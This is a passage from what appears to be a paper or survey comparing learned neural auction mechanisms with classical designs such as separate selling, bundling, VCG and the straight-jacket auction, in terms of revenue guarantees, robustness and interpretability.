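Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved that, for one bidder with independent values and no production costs, the better of separate selling and bundling always earns at least 40% of the optimal revenue. No learned rule in these experiments has such a guarantee, and some earned far less than 40% of the optimum. With three bidders and 30 goods whose copies cost 0.5 each, Lottery AMA earned 7% of what separate selling earned, and with ten bidders it lost money.

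A designer can get the classical revenue guarantee by estimating the revenue of the learned mechanism and the simple mechanisms on samples, then using whichever has the highest estimate. The mechanism remains truthful if the designer chooses before the bidders report. The guarantee then holds up to sampling error, and only where the theorem behind it applies.

Exactly truthful networks can lose revenue if their structure is too restrictive. Guo and colleagues show this for two such networks, MyerNet and MinMax, using an example with two bidders and one good. Bidder 1's value is 1 when its rival's value is 0, and 0.5 when the rival's value is a tiny ε. The best price for bidder 1 is 1 when the rival reports 0 and 0.5 when the rival reports ε, which earns 0.75 on average. MyerNet and MinMax earn at most 0.5 + ε, about a third less, because they cannot lower a bidder's price when a rival's report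 rises.

VCG also needs no estimate of the distribution. Suppose a designer learns a reserve of 0.5 for two bidders from samples that are uniform on [0, 1], but the values turn out to be uniform on [0, 0.5]. The designer sells nothing, while a second-price auction without a reserve would earn 1/6. Classical designs built for a particular distribution have the same weakness. When Ma and colleagues applied the straight-jacket formula to ten goods worth 0 or 1, it earned 1.99, while selling the goods separately earns 5.

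Classical rules are also easier to read. The straight-jacket auction for ten goods is a list of ten prices, and a two-part tariff is two numbers, so a bidder can work out its best purchase by hand. With TEDI, a bidder needs the network's parameters and a solver to check its outcome. It only has to confirm that its own report does not affect its prices, and does not need to understand how the designer trained the network.
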